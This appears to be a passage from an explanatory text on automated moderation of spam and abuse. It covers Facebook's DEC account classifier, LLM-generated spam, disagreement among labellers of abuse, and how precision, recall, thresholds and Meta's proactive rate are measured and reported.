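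A classifier with 20,000 features needs many labelled examples, but good labels took a lot of work because a reviewer had to consider hundreds of signals for each account. Facebook solved this by training in two stages. For the first stage, it gathered about 32 million low-effort labels of abusive accounts from user reports, known waves of attacks and simple rules, such as one for sending friend requests too quickly. It added 260 million randomly chosen accounts that it presumed to be acceptable. When reviewers checked a sample of the low-effort labels, between 90% and 95% were correct.

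A neural network learned from these labels to predict whether an account was fake, hijacked, spamming or scamming. Its last internal layer had 32 units, so it compressed the 20,000 features into 32 numbers. These numbers were an embedding of the account, comparable to a word embedding.

In the second stage, a much smaller classifier learned from those 32 numbers for each of 240,000 accounts that reviewers had labelled, half of them abusive. The first stage had already found which patterns of connections tend to go with abuse, so the second could use the reviewers' high-quality labels to correct the first stage's predictions. DeepText had similarly needed fewer labels because it learned from unlabelled posts first.

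Xu and colleagues tested three versions on accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks. They set the threshold so that 95% of the flagged accounts were abusive (95% precision). DEC caught 50% of the abusive accounts with both stages, compared with 22% when it used only the cheap labels. A classifier that used only each account's own behaviour could not reach 95% precision at any threshold. On a sample of all accounts, including those that other systems had caught, DEC found 98% of the abusive ones. The 50% figure is lower because the abusive accounts that had passed the early checks were harder to detect.

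In live use, DEC's precision stayed above 97% for the month that Facebook reported. Reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts each day and found that on average 3.8% were abusive. The engineers estimated that the share would have been 5.2% without DEC, a reduction of 27%. They calculated the 5.2% by adding the accounts that DEC had caught to those that remained. This assumes that other systems would not have caught any of DEC's accounts later, and that spammers did not open more accounts to replace the ones they lost.

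Spammers had sometimes adapted to Facebook's earlier detection systems within hours. The engineers had no reports of spammers adapting to DEC this way, and its performance was stable over the month. That is encouraging, but a month is short, and Facebook was measuring its own system.

DEC has less data to use when an account has few connections or little activity. It also classifies accounts rather than messages, so a mistake can make someone lose an account instead of a comment, though users could complete a check or ask for human review. It presumably wouldn't flag the person with the charity appeal, since their friends and groups look like anyone else's.

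### Scams in 2025 and 2026

Meta said it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. It also took down 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The 92% is a proactive rate that covers only ads Meta removed, so scam ads that both filters and users missed do not lower it.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about scam ads. The Commission described millions of deceptive ads that had produced billions of impressions in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which drew on an Associated Press report. The Commission also accused Meta of failing to detect the fake accounts behind the ads. Meta rejected the findings. The remedies in Abdullahi (2026), *EU Says Meta Failed to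 Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*, are better verification of advertisers and easier reporting, neither of which requires better analysis of the ads' text.

Meta's measures have also gone beyond text. In April 2025 it announced that accounts using certain spam tactics, such as captions unrelated to the picture, would reach only their followers and could not earn money from their posts, according to BetaNews' *Meta is taking steps to reduce 'spammy content on Facebook'* (2025). This reduces the reward for spam even when the post stays up.

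Meta has worked with police to trace whole networks of scammers. With help from the Singapore police, it acted against 3.7 million accounts, according to Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026). In October 2026, it joined 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries in an operation against West African networks. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) called the operation the largest of its kind.

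### When every copy is different

Near-duplicate matching relies on spammers reusing text, which they did because writing a thousand different messages took time. An LLM can now write those messages almost for free. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of coordinated campaigns on Telegram, points out that each message can be a separate paraphrase or translation, which removes much of the overlap that detectors rely on.

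SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot* documents a spam campaign that used an OpenAI model to write a different message for each website. The operator's software posted the messages through contact forms and chat boxes to advertise a dubious marketing service. It targeted more than 420,000 websites and spammed at least 80,000 of them. Because the wording varied, the advertised web domains were the easiest things to block, although the operator kept changing those too.

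The best measurements of machine-written spam's prevalence are for email. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated that LLMs had generated at least 51% of spam in April 2025. The figure was 14% for emails that impersonate a business contact, usually to obtain money. The researchers tested how often their detectors mistook human writing for a machine's by running the detectors on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. All the emails came from the security company Barracuda, which had already identified them as malicious, so the estimate leaves out any machine-written spam that Barracuda missed.

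Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and had not changed their strategies. The study also found signs that they were generating several versions of the same email. Both uses weaken text filters, because bad spelling and repeated wording were two of the easier clues to look for.

A platform could try to detect machine-written text, but social media posts give it little text to judge. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had LLMs imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors to distinguish the imitations from the users' own messages. They measured how often a detector would give a random AI message a higher score than a random human one; guessing would score 50%. Their best detector scored 97% on new messages from the same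 collection. On posts from real AI-powered bots on Twitter, the best result was 72%, and three general-purpose detectors scored 54% to 59%.

Even a perfect detector of LLM-written text would not settle whether a message was spam, because honest people use LLMs too. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that about 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial services had LLM help by late 2024. If machines wrote 51% of spam and 18% of honest messages, machine authorship would multiply the odds of spam by less than three, while the new account in the shop comment example multiplied them by 25. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two percentages come from different kinds of text. It should shrink as more honest writers use LLMs. By August 2026, nearly 25% of web pages contained AI-generated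 text, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

Embeddings partly solve the problem of reworded spam. Paraphrases of one advertisement should have embeddings that lie close together, so a filter can count messages with similar meanings instead of similar words. But a thousand people congratulating the same singer also write messages with similar meanings, so the filter has to rely more on how accounts behave to distinguish a spam campaign from ordinary users.

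Behaviour signals are getting weaker as well. Bots can now use LLMs to converse with real users and build elaborate networks, which makes follower counts and posting rates unreliable, according to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026). DEC's results predate this change. Its main idea probably still holds, because an LLM does not provide old accounts or control over other people's friends. But a bot that befriends real users through conversation can gain some of the connections that DEC treated as hard to fake.

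LLMs also make well-written, one-off scams cheap to produce in bulk. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested this on 7,700 people with an automated system that searched the web for each person's details and wrote an email to match. These emails got almost three times as many clicks per recipient as generic ones. The advantage was similar whether a human or an LLM had written the generic emails, so it came from the personal details rather than better prose. A thousand such emails may share no sentence, and each recipient sees only one. The platform may still be able to connect them through the sending accounts or the linked site, but if the scammer changes those as well, the platform may have to wait for a recipient to report one.

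## Abuse: who decides what the filter should learn

Even when two people know everything about an unpleasant comment, including who wrote it and why, they can disagree about whether it is abuse. Spam is less contentious, since most people will agree on whether a message is spam once they know which accounts sent it and where its link leads. Someone has to settle the disagreements about abuse before training starts, because every training example needs a label. Researchers have often done this by having a few paid annotators vote.

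### Kinds of abuse

An insult belittles a person or a group. Perspective defines insults more widely, to include any "negative comment" towards a person, according to the documentation of garak, a tool for testing language models. Taken literally, that definition covers "You played badly today."

A threat states or implies that the writer will harm someone. Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy bans credible threats. People often talk about violence casually, and the policy allows for this, so a joke about killing a friend who gives away an ending should stay up.

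Messages that are harmless individually can add up to harassment. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) includes repeated, unwanted contact under harassment. Some researchers use the word more broadly. For example, a Pew Research Center survey counted being called offensive names.

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group. Meta's current rule, *Hateful Conduct*, covers attacks based on characteristics such as race, national origin, religion, disability, sex and sexual orientation.

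"Toxicity" is the vaguest of these terms. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

The comments below are invented, and another reader might fill in some of the cells differently.

| Comment | Insult | Threat | Harassment | Hate speech | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
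| You are a worthless idiot. | yes | no | if repeated | no | yes |
| I know which bus you take home. (after a quarrel) | no | yes | if repeated | no | arguably |
| Good morning! How was the gym? (the fortieth message since she asked him to stop) | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Belgians are cockroaches. | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| No Belgians allowed in this café. | no | no | no | yes | arguably |
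| This article is complete crap. | no | no | no | no | yes |

A filter that scores each comment separately cannot detect harassment made up of messages that look harmless on their own, such as a fortieth unwanted greeting. Meta's estimate of the prevalence of bullying and harassment also omits such cases, because it counts only violations that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context.

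Whether a post counts as abuse also depends on its target. Meta allows harsher criticism of public figures than of private individuals, and gives children who are not public figures the most protection. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* gives these children extra protection from accusations of crime, so "Sam stole my bike" may break the rule if Sam is twelve and be acceptable if Sam is forty.

Raters find types of toxic comments hard to tell apart. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that even when participants all considered a comment toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. It also reports some form of disagreement on 85% of comments.

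### A platform's rule and a rater's question

In *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon studied personal attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and one another. They asked raters, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Raters could tick boxes for an attack on the recipient ("you suck"), an attack on a third party ("Bob sucks"), a quoted attack ("Bob said Henri sucks"), another kind of attack, or none. The question included these examples but no definition of an attack.

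Meta's rule on hateful conduct is far longer and draws the line elsewhere. "Bob sucks" is an attack under the Wikipedia question but isn't hateful conduct, because it isn't about a protected characteristic. "Belgians are savages" breaks Meta's rule, but "A third of Belgians are savages" apparently doesn't, because the rule exempts attacks on less than half of a group. Meta also bans allegations of mental illness based on most protected characteristics but allows them when they are based on gender or sexual orientation. Its rule would therefore allow someone to tell a gay stranger that being gay made him mentally ill, though most people answering the Wikipedia question would probably mark that as an attack.

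Another difference is the treatment of quoted attacks. Meta allows people to repeat a slur to condemn or report it, if their intention is clear. Wulczyn and colleagues included a separate box for labeling quoted attacks but did not use those labels in the study, so a comment reporting an attack could apparently be counted as an attack.

A classifier trained on the Wikipedia labels would therefore enforce Meta's rule badly, even if it predicted every label correctly. Labels made for Meta's own rule can also go out of date. An earlier version of the rule banned expressions of contempt for a protected group, such as "I despise" and "I don't respect", but the current version doesn't list them. Labels that raters assigned under the earlier version may now be wrong, even though the raters made no mistake.

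### Where labels go wrong

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, tried to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive. They collected tweets containing words from a public list of hate terms and asked at least three raters to label each one as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. They gave raters a definition and a paragraph of explanation, and told them to consider context and not to label a tweet hate speech just because it contained an offensive word. Each tweet received the label chosen by the majority of its raters, which produced 24,802 labelled tweets.

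A majority of raters labeled 5% of the tweets hate speech, but the raters unanimously labeled only 1.3% that way, so about three-quarters of the hate-speech labels had at least one dissenter. The crowdsourcing company reported an agreement score of 92%, but this is a poor measure of agreement on hate speech because so few of the tweets were close to being hate speech.

Some of the labels were wrong. One user asked in a tweet why nobody was boycotting the "racist 'redskins'", at the time the name of an American football team. Raters marked the tweet as hateful because it contained a slur, although the user was opposing racism. Davidson and colleagues suspected that raters had skimmed such tweets and reacted to single words, despite the instructions. Raters also missed some hate speech that the classifier caught.

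The raters also tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful and sexist words as only offensive, although the definition they received covered language that expresses hatred towards any targeted group or is meant to humiliate its members. The classifier learned this distinction from the raters.

The classifier used n-gram counts and a few other features. Its overall precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.90, but for hate speech they were only 0.44 and 0.61. Precision was low partly because hate speech was rare, with about 1,500 offensive tweets for every 100 hateful ones. The classifier caught 61 of the 100 and wrongly flagged about 75 (5%) of the 1,500 as hateful. Many of these contained rap lyrics or everyday slang, and such mistakes can bias a filter against particular dialects. The hateful tweets it missed included one that called people "foreign filth" without using any slur.

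### Three votes to two

Suppose a man writes "Smile, love, you'd be prettier" under a stranger's photo. Two of five raters call the comment abusive and three call it acceptable, so the label is "acceptable". A model that always predicts the majority label gets this comment right on an ordinary test, but its prediction contradicts two of the five raters, and predicting "abusive" would contradict three.

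Now suppose the test set has ten comments, with five raters for each.

| Number of comments | Votes on each (abusive to acceptable) | Majority label | Votes the model contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 to 5 | acceptable | 0 |
| 1 | 5 to 0 | abusive | 0 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | abusive | 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | acceptable | 4 |

The model's labels match 100% of the majority labels and 90% of the 50 individual votes. However, they differ from four of the 13 votes for "abusive". This disagreement is hard to see in the overall score because most comments are harmless and nobody disputes them.

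Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten people label each of 115,737 Wikipedia comments, and used the share of raters who saw an attack as the training label rather than the majority's verdict. If seven of ten raters saw an attack, the label was 0.7. Only about 1% of randomly chosen comments were attacks, so the team added comments that users blocked for personal attacks had written around the time of each block.

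Training on vote shares instead of majority labels improved the classifier even at predicting the majority's judgment. The best version scored a random attack above a random acceptable comment 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the same design trained on majority labels. The gain is small, but it required no extra labels. Majority labels discard the difference between a comment that six of ten people found abusive and one that all ten did.

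On this measure, the classifier predicted the majority view of ten raters better than the pooled judgment of three other raters did, and about as well as that of five. That is impressive for a program that counts groups of characters. However, the raters agreed only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team knew little about its 4,053 raters, whose idea of a personal attack may differ from that of Wikipedia's editors.

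### Counting the dissenters

Some disagreement arises only because a rater misreads a comment or would answer differently on another day. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to remove such slips and measure the remaining disagreement. They used a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, in which some raters had labelled the same comment twice.

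Let *p* be the chance that a rater gives an answer other than their usual one. With two possible answers, a rater's two labels for a comment differ only if exactly one of them is a slip, so the share of repeated labels that differ is

*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

For comments that between 55% and 60% of raters called toxic, *r* was 0.291, which makes *p* about 0.176. Now take a comment that six of ten raters called toxic, and let *s* be the share who really hold that view. The observed 60% consists of people who hold the view and didn't slip, plus people who hold the opposite view and did:

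0.6 = *s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p*.

This gives an *s* of about 0.65. After the correction, roughly 35% of raters still disagree with the majority, compared with 40% before it.

Gordon and colleagues then tested a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label, and a real one based on a popular design from a public competition. The ranking score below is the measure Wulczyn and colleagues used, written as a number between 0 and 1.

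| Classifier and test | Precision | Recall | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, against majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imaginary, against individual raters | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Real, against majority labels | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Real, against individual raters | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The recall of 0.49 means that about half of all "toxic" judgments were about comments that the majority considered acceptable. The real classifier's ranking score fell from an apparently near-perfect 0.97 to 0.73. Scores fell much less on tasks with less room for opinion. A classifier that always predicted the majority's answer was still 91% accurate at recognising objects in pictures and 99.7% accurate at choosing the right meaning of a word.

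The exact size of the drop is uncertain. When the team estimated slips by a different method, the imaginary classifier's recall was 0.62. The method also counts a rater as dissatisfied whenever the classifier differs from their usual answer, although a rater who wavers might accept either answer. But better language models cannot raise the imaginary classifier's scores, because it already predicts every majority correctly. To reduce the disagreement, a platform has to change the question or the raters.

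### Letting a written policy decide

A platform can write a detailed rule, train raters to apply it and treat their decisions as correct, instead of asking raters for their own opinions. This could remove much of the disagreement, since people can dislike a rule and still agree on what it bans. For example, Meta allows some gendered cursing about a romantic break-up, and a rater who finds that exception absurd can still recognise a post that falls under it. The raters in Jigsaw's collection were judging toxicity, so their disagreements may overstate how often trained reviewers would disagree when applying a rule.

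Detailed criteria can produce consistent labels. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two people used a list of criteria to identify personal attacks and agreed on 96 of 100 comments. Because attacks were rare, they would have agreed on about 87 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69. The check was small, and the criteria were debatable. Accusing someone of a logical fallacy counted as a personal attack, so "That's a straw man" would qualify. Two raters can apply that criterion consistently even if most users think it's silly.

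Experts also disagree, which is the main objection to relying on them. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which moderators of a popular Reddit community disagreed on 29% of removed posts, and another in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. Meta's rule leaves much to judgment, such as whether an insult is "serious" and whether a speaker's intention is clear. Trained raters also cost more, so a platform can afford fewer labels.

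A written policy also lets the people who write it settle the dispute. When Meta dropped "I despise" from its list of banned expressions, it changed what counted as a correct label, whatever its users or raters thought. But users can at least read a published rule and argue against it, which they can't do when the standard is the majority view of 4,053 anonymous raters.

### Letting communities choose the raters

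*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead preserves disagreement among raters. Its system predicts how each individual rater would judge a new comment. Whoever runs the filter then chooses a jury, for instance six women and six men, whose predicted judgments decide the outcome.

Suppose 70% of the women and 20% of the men among the raters would call "Smile, love, you'd be prettier" abusive. A jury of six women and six men would cast an average of 5.4 votes out of 12 for "abusive", so the comment would usually stay up. With nine women and three men, the average would be 6.9, and the filter would usually remove the comment. A support group for women who have experienced harassment might choose the jury with nine women, and a forum for stand-up comedians might choose the evenly split one.

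The system predicts how individual people would rate a comment, rather like a film recommendation service predicts how they would rate a film. It learned from 107,620 comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with 17,280 raters in all. To predict a person's rating, it combines an embedding of the comment with embeddings of the person and the groups they belong to. To decide on a comment, it randomly draws 100 juries that fit the chosen description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages.

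An ordinary classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.61 for the jury system. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only each rater's group memberships had an error of 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from accounting for differences between individuals within the same groups.

The team asked moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord and from Reddit, to choose juries for an imaginary social network. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White members found in the pool of raters behind the original labels. On average, they reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mainly on comments that had divided raters. The choice of jury therefore matters, but the study had no independent standard for a correct decision, so it does not show that the new decisions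 were better.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues raise several objections to their own system. Someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist filter. A platform could blame the jury for an unpopular removal and avoid taking a position. The system needs private facts about raters, such as their sexual orientation, and these could leak. Choosing jurors by group also encourages the idea that everyone in a group thinks alike, although the software shows how much a group's members differ.

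A platform can only remove a comment for everyone or leave it up for everyone, so two communities that want different juries can't both get the one they want. Juries suit decisions that affect only the people who choose the jury, such as which comments to hide under a user's own posts. Instagram's 2017 filter already gave users a crude version of that choice, since they could turn the filter off.

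A model may not be able to represent dissenters well enough. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) used 46 datasets to test 15 methods of predicting individual people's ratings. Predictions tended to be worse for people who often disagreed with other raters, the people whose views a majority vote already discards. Predictions were not significantly better for people who had supplied more ratings, so collecting more ratings from each dissenter may not solve the problem.

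A cheaper way to simulate a jury is to tell an LLM to answer as particular kinds of people. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) tested this on hate speech and abuse in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*. The models used only some of the personal details they received, and their answers tended towards an aggregate view. On a close call such as the "Smile, love" comment, a platform that wants to know what a minority thinks may still have to ask people in that minority.

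## Accuracy: precision, recall and the choice of threshold

Once a platform has chosen its rule and its raters, engineers can compare a filter's decisions with the raters' labels and count the mistakes. Because nearly all comments are harmless, the same mistakes can make a filter look excellent or useless, depending on how engineers report them.

### Three ways to count mistakes

Besides false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), a test counts true positives (TP), the violating comments that the filter acted on, and true negatives (TN), the acceptable comments that it left alone. The usual measures are:

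precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

In the earlier example of ten invented comments, the filter with a threshold of 0.8 removed three of the four abusive comments and one of the six acceptable ones, the joke about how a series ends. Precision and recall are both 75% (3/4), and the false-positive rate is about 17% (1/6). Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases precision to 100% but lowers recall to 50%. At 0.7, precision is only 60%, and recall stays at 75% because the abusive comment the filter still misses scores 0.12.

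Raising the threshold can never increase recall, because the filter removes fewer comments and no new ones. It usually increases precision, because the comments the filter stops removing are those with the lowest scores among the ones it removed before.

### When abuse is rare

Suppose a filter catches 90% of abusive comments and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones. Its precision still depends on what share of the comments are abusive. The table shows the filter's results for 20,000 comments on two imaginary forums.

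| | One comment in 10 is abusive | One comment in 200 is abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments | 2,000 | 100 |
| Abusive comments caught (90%) | 1,800 | 90 |
| Acceptable comments | 18,000 | 19,900 |
| Acceptable comments flagged (1%) | 180 | 199 |
| Precision | 1,800 / 1,980 = 91% | 90 / 289 = 31% |

The filter is equally good at telling abuse from other comments on both forums. On the calmer one, though, more than two-thirds of the comments it flags are innocent. If *π* is the share of comments that are abusive, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

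precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

To get back to 91% precision on the calmer forum without losing recall, the filter could wrongly flag at most nine of the 19,900 acceptable comments. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.045%, or 22 times lower than before.

Filters look more accurate in laboratory tests than on live sites, partly because test collections can contain a higher share of abuse. Wulczyn and colleagues, for example, added comments from blocked users. This makes sense for training, but precision measured on such a collection will be higher than precision on the live site.

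### "Wrong 1 percent of the time"

Instagram's 2017 filter for offensive comments was "built to be wrong 1 percent of the time", according to Thompson's *Wired* article, copied in onzonex's *Instagram Unleashes an AI System to Blast Away Nasty Comments* (2017). The article doesn't specify 1% of what, and the possible meanings are very different on the calmer forum, where 100 of 20,000 comments are abusive.

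| 1% of what? | Equivalent measure | What the target would allow |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 99% of decisions correct | 200 mistakes of any kind |
| Acceptable comments | false-positive rate of 1% | hiding 199 acceptable comments |
| Hidden comments | precision of 99% | hiding one acceptable comment for every 99 abusive ones |
| Abusive comments | recall of 99% | missing one abusive comment, and hiding any number of acceptable ones |

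An error target of 1% of all comments would be almost worthless. A filter that hid nothing would make 100 mistakes and easily meet it, while the filter in the previous table, with 209 mistakes, would narrowly fail.

The 1% figure appears in the article's discussion of false positives, so it is probably either the share of acceptable comments that Instagram would hide or the share of hidden comments that were acceptable. Most of the hidden comments could have been harmless under the first definition, but only 1% would have been under the second.

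Systrom's own remarks don't settle the matter. "If you go for accuracy, you misclassify a bunch of stuff", he told Thompson, apparently using "accuracy" to mean catching as many bad comments as possible, which is recall. He did not want Instagram to block friends who were joking with each other, but he expected it sometimes would. He weighed those errors against the really bad comments the filter would block.

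### Choosing the threshold from the costs

That question has an exact answer if the platform can say how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a comment breaks the rule, C_FP the cost of removing an acceptable comment and C_FN the cost of leaving up a violating one. Removing the comment is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. The platform should remove the comment when

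(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN.

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed insult, it is 0.8. If missing a death threat is nine times as bad as removing a joke, it is 0.1, and the platform should remove some comments that are probably jokes. A platform therefore needs a different threshold for each rule. The formula doesn't determine how bad each mistake is. A wrongful removal mostly harms the comment's author, and a missed threat mostly harms its target.

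In 2020 Facebook typically removed a post automatically if its systems estimated a probability of about 90% or more that the post broke the rule on violence and incitement, according to a Bloomberg report in Daily Maverick. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.9 would mean that Facebook considered a wrongful removal nine times as bad as missed incitement. That seems odd, but Facebook had options other than deleting a post or leaving it alone.

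Suppose a post has probability *p* of breaking the rules, and reviewers are always right. Wrongly removing the post or wrongly leaving it up counts as a loss of 10, and a human review counts as a loss of 1. Review then has a lower expected loss than automatic removal when (1 − *p*) × 10 is more than 1, or *p* is below 0.9, and a lower expected loss than leaving the post alone when *p* × 10 is more than 1, or *p* is above 0.1. The platform should therefore send posts between 0.1 and 0.9 to a reviewer and automatically remove only those above 0.9, even though the two mistakes are equally bad. If reviewers become scarcer and the loss from a review rises to 3, the review range narrows to 0.3–0.7, and software makes more of the doubtful decisions. Demotion also belongs in the middle range, because showing an acceptable post to fewer people does less harm than deleting it.

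### When a score is not a probability

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies. For example, about 80% of the comments that score about 0.8 should break the rule. A classifier can rank comments well without being calibrated, since halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged.

Rare abuse also complicates the choice of threshold. Suppose engineers train a classifier on a collection in which half the comments are abusive, and its scores are well calibrated for that collection. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a comment is abusive. On a live forum where one comment in 200 is abusive, the odds before reading a comment are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence now gives odds of 9 to 199, or a probability of about 4%. To remove only comments with at least a 0.8 probability of being abusive, the platform would have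 to set the score threshold at about 0.9987.

Engineers can correct the scores by labelling a random sample of live comments, grouping them by score and checking what share of each group breaks the rule. They have to repeat this from time to time, because a spam wave or an election can change how common abuse is.

With calibrated scores, precision is the average score of the removed comments. A threshold of 0.9 therefore gives precision above 90%, because many removed comments score well above 0.9. If a filter removes 100 comments that score 0.9 and 300 that score 0.99, its precision is nearly 97%, but one in ten of the comments at the threshold is removed by mistake. A company can truthfully report very high precision even if it wrongly removes borderline posts quite often.

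### Why the proactive rate is not recall

Facebook for years gave the most prominence to a different percentage. The proactive rate is the share of the violating content acted on that the company found before any user reported it. Suppose users publish 10,000 violating posts and the platform removes 500 of them, 480 found by machine and 20 reported by users. Then

proactive rate = 480 / 500 = 96%

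recall = 500 / 10,000 = 5%.

The 9,500 posts that stay up don't affect the proactive rate. The rate can also improve without the machine finding anything more. If the platform makes reporting harder and removes only five posts after user reports, the rate rises to 99% and recall falls slightly.

Around 2019, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made changes that reduced the number of complaints, according to internal documents described in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article. This made its AI look more successful in published figures than it was. A change of definition can have a similar effect. Until 2023, when someone reported a post, Facebook also counted the comments on it as reported. When it stopped doing so, proactive rates for several kinds of violation rose, according to Meta's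 *Corrections and adjustments*.

The share of hate-speech removals made by AI is easy to mistake for the share of all hate speech caught. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress in March 2021 that an AI did more than 95% of the hate-speech removals. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* collected news stories from the year before that misreported similar figures as Facebook catching about 95% of all hate speech. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) restated Zuckerberg's claim as the company removing 94% of the hate speech it found, which is different from finding 94% of the hate speech it removed.

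### The internal estimates and Facebook's reply

Facebook employees gave much lower estimates of the share of hate speech that the company removed. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that the posts removed by automated systems accounted for just 2% of the views of hate speech that broke the rules. The engineer thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10% to 20% in the short or medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team put the share at 3% to 5% for hate speech and 0.6% for violence and incitement. These figures became public later that year through documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former product manager.

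One of the memos Kissane quotes links the low recall to the threshold. Its author described the usual method of labelling a hundred thousand pieces of content, training a classifier and deleting automatically at 95% precision, and thought this was "never going to make much of a dent". At 95% precision, the classifier can delete only the posts it scores as most likely to break the rules. Facebook's system for finding abusive accounts, DEC, caught half of its targets at the same precision, but it could use thousands of facts about each account's connections, while a classifier for hateful posts often has only the words of the post.

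The *Journal* described the estimates as shares of views, while the memo refers to hate speech "posted", and the two can differ a lot if the filter is better at catching posts that spread widely. Kissane warns that the disclosed excerpts are the ones that contradict Facebook's public statements, so views from colleagues who disagreed may be missing. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, objected that the figure counted only automatic removals, not posts that the company had demoted or that human reviewers had taken down. The company would not say how much it demoted, so outsiders could not calculate how much a fuller count would change the figure.

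Measuring recall also takes a lot of labeling, because nobody has a list of the violations that a filter missed. The platform has to label a random sample of all content. If five views in 10,000 are of hate speech, a sample of 100,000 views will contain about 50 such views, but chance could easily make the count 40 or 60.

In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, responded to the leaks by arguing that critics were looking at the wrong measure. He conceded that the proactive rate, by then over 97%, "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He preferred prevalence, the share of content views that are of hate speech. It had fallen by almost half in nine months, to about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000. He said Facebook set a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would remove posts by people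 who were describing or condemning hate speech. In less certain cases, it used other measures, such as demoting posts.

Low recall and falling prevalence can occur together. Suppose each of the 10,000 violating posts would get 1,000 views if Facebook did nothing, or 10 million views in all. If Facebook removes 500 posts before anyone sees them and halves the views of the rest, total views of hate speech fall by more than half, to 4.75 million, although 95% of the posts are still up.

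Prevalence is the better measure of what an average user sees, but it also has limits. Fortune (2020) reported that the Anti-Defamation League, a civil-rights group, had calculated from an earlier prevalence figure that people could be seeing hate speech up to 10 billion times a week. Facebook answered that nobody should draw conclusions about the average user's experience from such totals. But an average of five views in 10,000 doesn't show whether exposure is spread evenly or concentrated among a few people. Prevalence also falls if people watch more harmless videos, even if they see as much hate speech as before. Hate speech could also become less common for reasons unrelated to the filter, though Rosen credited improved AI with a significant part of the drop.

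Facebook invited the accounting firm EY to audit its figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY found them fairly stated under Facebook's chosen criteria, according to Meta (2022). The audit covered prevalence, the proactive rate, appeals, restored content and the amount of content acted on. It did not cover recall or precision, which were not among the published figures.

### Meta's published precision

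Meta first published its precision in December 2025, reporting more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of that year. For the end of June 2026, the averages were about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so mistakes on Instagram fell from about 13 in every 100 removals to about eight.

Meta bases these figures on relabelled samples of removed content in multiple languages. Because a sample is never exact, it calculates a range that should contain the true figure 95 times out of 100. That range accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for mistakes by the people who relabel the content. If they share a misunderstanding with the original reviewers, they will confirm the errors it caused.

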